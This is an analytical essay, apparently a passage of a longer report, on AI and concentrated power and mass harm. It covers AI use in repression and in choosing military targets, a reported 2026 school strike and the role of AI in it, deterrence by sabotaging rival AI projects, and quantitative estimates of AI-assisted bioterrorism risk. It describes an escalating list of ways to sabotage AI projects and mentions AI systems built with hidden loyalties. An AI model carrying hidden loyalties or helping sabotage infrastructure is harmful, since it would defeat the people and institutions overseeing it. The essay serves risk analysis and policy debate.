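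Armies also adopt technology slowly. The American government chose Lockheed Martin in 2001 to build the F-35 fighter, but the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to test it and change how they work. Even a superintelligent designer would need factories, materials and tests to turn a design into an army. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain control of the world, though it had few bombs at first and chose not to attack the Soviet Union.

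The main reply is that the same lead would matter more if progress were faster. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a company that started four months before its rivals would be about as far ahead of them as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page. His estimate leaves a 60% chance of slower progress, which a shortage of computing power could plausibly cause.

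The size of the lead needed also depends on what its owner wants to do with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A cyberweapon that destroyed a rival's infrastructure would bring subnuclear dominance, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A strategic monopoly would require a way to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or to shoot down its missiles, which would take an enormous amount of physical equipment.

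Seizing power at home requires much less than dominating the world. A president already commands the army and doesn't have to defeat a foreign nuclear force, so a modest advantage in surveillance and political strategy might be enough. Rival companies a few months behind would offer little protection if they obeyed the same president. The evidence for close competition is therefore a better argument against world domination by one company than against a coup by a head of state.

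### What governments already do with AI

Governments have used AI for repression for years. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China. The system behind the app collected data on residents and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for using a lot of electricity or avoiding their front door. UNOG Newsroom's *Iran Fact Finding Mission* (2025) reports that UN investigators condemned surveillance in Iran as part of a concerted effort to crush dissent. The investigators also described the use of facial recognition to find women who broke the headscarf law.

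These systems are far simpler than frontier models, so a repressive state doesn't need superintelligence to benefit from AI. But it still needs officers to make the arrests, and the coup argument depends on AI removing that need. Companies can prevent some of this by refusing to help, but not if the government runs its own model or one it has downloaded. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked for help designing surveillance tools.

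### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States has used AI at scale to choose military targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the system condenses hours or days of work into minutes. The version used in the US-Israeli war on Iran included Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

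On that day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Just Security, a law and policy journal, identified it as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. In May the American commander in the region acknowledged that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

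There is also wide agreement that the target information was out of date. Years earlier, the US had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database. This account comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

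AI's share of the blame is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. By September, according to 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. Some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

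The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a different account, reported by CNN. Three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's targeting software contained such alerts. If so, people overrode a warning rather than trusting a machine too much, though both could have happened at different stages. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the former general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, but that the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October.

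Whether the attack was a war crime is also unsettled. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reported that the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found the United States had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. That is compatible with the account of outdated records, since the attackers could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the attack was a war crime. Other UN inquiries use the same standard of proof, which is lower than a criminal court's.

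None of these accounts suggests that anyone used AI to kill children deliberately, so Minab is evidence about recklessness, not malice. It is relevant to seizures of power because it shows how human approval can become a formality. If a proper check took two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day would require 250 people working eight-hour shifts. With fewer people or rushed checks, someone still approves each strike but has little chance of noticing one that should not happen.

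Maven took almost nine years to reach this scale after the Pentagon started it in 2017, which supports the sceptics who expect armies to adopt AI slowly. But Claude was part of a war only 15 months after Palantir and Anthropic announced, in November 2024, that they would offer it to American defence agencies. Once an army has the software in place, it can apparently add a better model quite quickly.

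### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose to prevent world domination by deterrence. If one state seemed close to controlling a superintelligence, or to losing control of one, its rivals would disable the project. Knowing this, no state would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it more or less exists already because AI projects are easy to sabotage. The threatened actions rise in severity:

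1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it. Hendrycks and colleagues say this would take three to five times as long to build and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, while hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Since even a rumour of a buried data centre might provoke an attack, they want states to agree not to build them, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. That treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

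The most obvious danger is war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missiles. AISI's hacking tests suggest that cyber sabotage is still feasible, but better AI could eventually strengthen defences as well. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

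Mistakes could also start a conflict. If a state rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from attacking, including retaliation, at 10, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of dominance exceeds 10%. The state would therefore attack even if it thought the rival's project was 89% likely to be harmless. Inspections could provide better information, and the plan suggests AI inspectors might check a data centre without revealing its secrets, though the technology for this is still speculative. Rivals would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is harder if the decisive progress comes from software inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

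*Against racing to AGI* doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently, though it might slow both sides for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a permanent stalemate either, so this is a weaker objection than the risk of war. More seriously, the plan protects states from one another but not citizens from their own rulers. A foreign government might not risk war to stop a coup, especially if it didn't expect the new ruler to threaten it.

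### Spreading access or guarding it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that everyone should have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with centrally controlled AI that would automate all valuable work. He also said Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open.

That qualification matters because people can use a model without controlling it. If a billion people use a model on Meta's computers, Meta can still change it, withdraw it or keep a better one for itself. Publishing the weights removes that control, but it also gives the model to terrorists and criminals. Even then, power would be far from equal, because a person with one rented server cannot match a company that can run millions of copies.

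The alternative is to keep the strongest systems in a few places under outside supervision. This reduces the risk of misuse by small groups but raises the risk of misuse by the people in charge. A single government project would have the largest effect on both risks. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a project could improve security and reduce racing, but they advise against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. No rival would have the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on a single supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an American project of this kind, arguing that China would probably attack it.

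Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing each ability as widely as its dangers allow:

| Ability | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing it | Wide release would spread weapons |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, others later | Defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors | Nobody can then build in loyalties that others are unable to detect |
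| Strategy | The public in most cases; otherwise all political parties, auditors and foreign governments | No one gains an overwhelming advantage |

This middle position is more convincing than either extreme because the two dangers come largely from different abilities. An AI that gives good political advice would be of little help to a terrorist if everyone had it, but could be dangerous if only a president did. A president would gain little from exclusive access to biological knowledge, but one terrorist could do enormous harm with it. Hacking is the hardest case because it is useful to both criminals and coup plotters.

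The plan also depends on overseers who are independent of one another. Suppose three bodies must approve any use of a military AI system, and each has a 10% chance of going along with an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three go along is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If one president appoints and can dismiss the heads of all three, the chance could be close to one in ten. Overseers also need to see the models that companies haven't released. When METR examined Anthropic, the company decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

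## Estimating the risk from its separate steps

A simple formula combines the evidence on motives, access and ability:

Expected attacks a year = people or groups who would try × share who get a capable system × chance that they succeed

Multiplying the result by the average harm per attack gives the expected harm. With invented figures, suppose that 100 people a year would try:

- If 10% of them get a capable system and 0.1% of those succeed, 100 × 10% × 0.1% = 0.01, or one attack a century.
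- If 50% get one and 1% of those succeed, 100 × 50% × 1% = 0.5, or one attack every two years.

If each attack killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year in the first case and 50,000 in the second. So two people could agree on the number of attackers and still disagree fiftyfold about the danger. Experiments may not settle the disagreement, because even a trial with 150 participants would produce an average of only 0.15 successes if the success rate were 0.1%, and 1.5 if it were 1%. A trial in which nobody succeeded would be compatible with either rate.

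### Filling in the formula for one danger

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI estimated six inputs for one narrow danger and rated the evidence for each. The danger is that up to five people acting on their own make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Where the table gives three figures, they are for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

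| Input | Estimate without major help from AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | High |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | Low |
| Share of those who could also do it secretly and release it | 65%; 26%; 26% | Medium |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | Low |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic this large | 20% | Low |
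| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | High |

Three of the six inputs are little better than informed guesses, and any error in them carries through to the answer. The "high" rating for deaths also seems generous, because the figure comes from natural pandemics and nobody has started an epidemic like this deliberately.

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each using a random value for every input from that input's plausible range. The central result was a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, or about one every 670 years, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Expected deaths came to about 2,000 a year.

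He then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In one, a trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of graduates who can make an influenza virus. In the other, graduates with AI write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The number of people able to carry out the work would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk would rise only sevenfold, to about 1%, because most of the newly able people are less likely to try than a trained biologist. The sevenfold rise also depends on a guess that easier success would double the share of non-biologists who try. Without that doubling, his central figures give roughly a fourfold rise.

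Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower, at 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. But they had read Righetti's draft first, which may have pulled their answers towards his, and some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

The estimate leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons such as anthrax that don't spread between people, so the total biological risk must be higher. On the other hand, it assumes that nobody adds new safeguards in response to the more capable AI.

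### How many people would try

Terrorists have rarely killed anyone with biological weapons. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* counts 390 attacks of these kinds between 1970 and 2018, excluding those by states. They killed 930 people, but only nine of them died in the 31 biological attacks.

Counts of attempts are harder to interpret. START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, from a consortium of terrorism researchers, records 593 events between 1990 and 2024, but an event need not be a serious attempt. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that in an earlier version of the data, a group merely discussing such a weapon could count. Other cases never become public. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years,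 but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

To estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic, Righetti compared four methods. These are the results for science and engineering graduates, except where noted:

| Method | People per million per year |
|---|---|
| Count past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if they could | About 0.01 |
| Assume attempts worldwide are as common as known plots to kill US presidents | About 0.1 |
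| Multiply the number of people with certain extreme beliefs by how often extremists turn violent (not specific to graduates) | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Ask experts and superforecasters | 0.01 to 100 |

The highest figure is five million times the lowest. Righetti treated the beliefs method as a minimum and the survey as a maximum, partly because some respondents seemed to have misread the question, and settled on 0.03. If people who lack the skill are as willing as those who have it, then by his rates two or three people worldwide would spend at least a month on this in a given year, and nearly all of them would fail.

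Most would also give up. Righetti estimates from studies of past plots that about a third of those who put in one month would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. An AI system that was useful only to people willing to work for a year would therefore help few of them, while one that cut the work to a few weeks would help many more.

Groups and individuals have different motives. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. A person acting alone has fewer people to protect from such a disease.

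### When a tiny share is enough

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that if destruction became easy enough, a very small share of malicious people could cause it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless that civilisation changes drastically.

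His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. If making a bomb had been easy, a ban on research would have failed because other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass.

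The argument has four steps:

1. Some technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Governments can't watch everyone closely enough to stop them in advance, and no world authority can make countries cooperate.
3. In a large population, a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. If enough people have the technology, some of them will belong to this residual, and devastation becomes extremely likely.

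Suppose each person able to carry out an attack has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, which is an invented figure. The chance of at least one attack that year is then 0.01% if 1,000 people are able, and 1 − e^(−10), or more than 99.99%, if 100 million are.

The more damage an attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

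He thinks it is an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. If it does, he says, a general defence would require far stronger policing and global governance, including live surveillance of everyone.

Critics question both the danger and the remedy. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* points out that terrorists usually want something, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and, the essay suggests, probably less competent. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

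Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that invention isn't a blind draw, because researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. He also argues that the number of malicious people can change, and that totalitarian rule creates more of them. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which isn't evidence of how often this happens. But if he is right, a surveillance state could produce some of the attackers it was meant to catch.

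Surveillance could also do more harm than the attacks it prevented, a danger that *Democratising Risk* calls "response risk". If a system could find every terrorist, a ruler could also use it to find every opponent.

Bostrom's arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on whether a technology this destructive and this easy to use is possible. Today's AI is far from making biological weapons that easy. In Active Site's trial, only about one in 20 novices using AI finished even the harmless core tasks. A superintelligent system might change that, and Bostrom's argument shows why its owners could not rely for safety on nearly all users being decent.

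### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Instead of estimating each step, researchers can ask specialists for the overall probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

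Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because participants may have assumed that a model this good on the test would also help greatly in a real laboratory. Active Site's trial did not find such a large benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another 77 forecasters before that trial's results were known, and 65 of them again afterwards. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the risk from misuse alone would be lower.

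Answers varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Respondents who had best predicted the trial's results gave lower estimates than the rest, but in the 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

Williams and colleagues asked experts how safeguards would change the risk in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. As of late 2026, those conditions don't hold, because open-weight models are only months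 behind the frontier and screening laws are patchy.

Nor do these forecasts independently confirm Righetti's calculation. He worked on both studies and used the survey as one of his sources.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying percentages works only if each one describes the people who have already got through the earlier steps. If 10% of people could make a virus and 10% could avoid the police, the share who could do both would be 1% if the two abilities were unrelated, but could be as high as 10% if the same patient, careful people are good at both. Righetti therefore raised his estimate of the share of novices who could manage the practical side, from about 20% in general to a higher figure for those who had succeeded in the laboratory. He gives that higher figure as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places, so the final estimate depends partly on which one a reader uses.

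The inputs can also affect one another, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If the only change is that the number willing to try rises to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they exceed 100,000.

A real attack involves obstacles that a test leaves out, and ignoring them is another common error. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and supplies, and they had no police to avoid. Even a dramatic result in such a trial would change only some of the inputs to a risk estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

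Past attack rates can mislead when attackers' abilities are changing. Righetti counted about two past plotters, but making a virus was harder then, and others may not have tried because it looked hopeless. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But new opportunities don't always attract attackers. COVID-19, for example, doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

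### What quiet years can prove

The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe is reassuring only if we can confirm it. START's data stop in 2024, and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. If we count attacks by armies, we might also have to include the Minab school strike. As for private attackers, federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chatbot to research explosives. The blast injured several people but killed only the bomber.

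Suppose that a thorough search found no mass-casualty attack by private people using AI in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in four years is e^(−4r). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

- e^(−4r) = 0.05
- r = ln(20) ÷ 4 = about 0.75 a year

Four years without an attack would therefore be compatible with an average of three attacks every four years. They would still be useful evidence in the invented example. Four such years have a 14% chance at a rate of one attack every two years and a 96% chance at one a century, so they favour the lower rate by about seven to one. But they would barely help to distinguish Righetti's 0.15% a year from his 1%, because they are very likely under both. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% a year would take about 300 years without an attack.

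Even 0.75 is too low a bound if the danger is new. The calculation uses the same rate for all four years, but the chatbots of 2022 gave attackers very little help. If AI has provided serious help for only one of those years, the bound is about three attacks a year.

Years without an attack also don't show why none happened. Mass destruction may be harder than it looks, the people who want it may be incompetent, or existing defences may be working. If defences were preventing attacks but a government believed that mass destruction was just too difficult, it might dismantle those defences.

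Records of failed and abandoned plots would be more useful than a few more years without an attack, because they are direct evidence of how many people try. Governments probably have some of this information already. But police may keep foiled plots secret, and Righetti notes that American state and local forces have no general duty to report plots they handle themselves.
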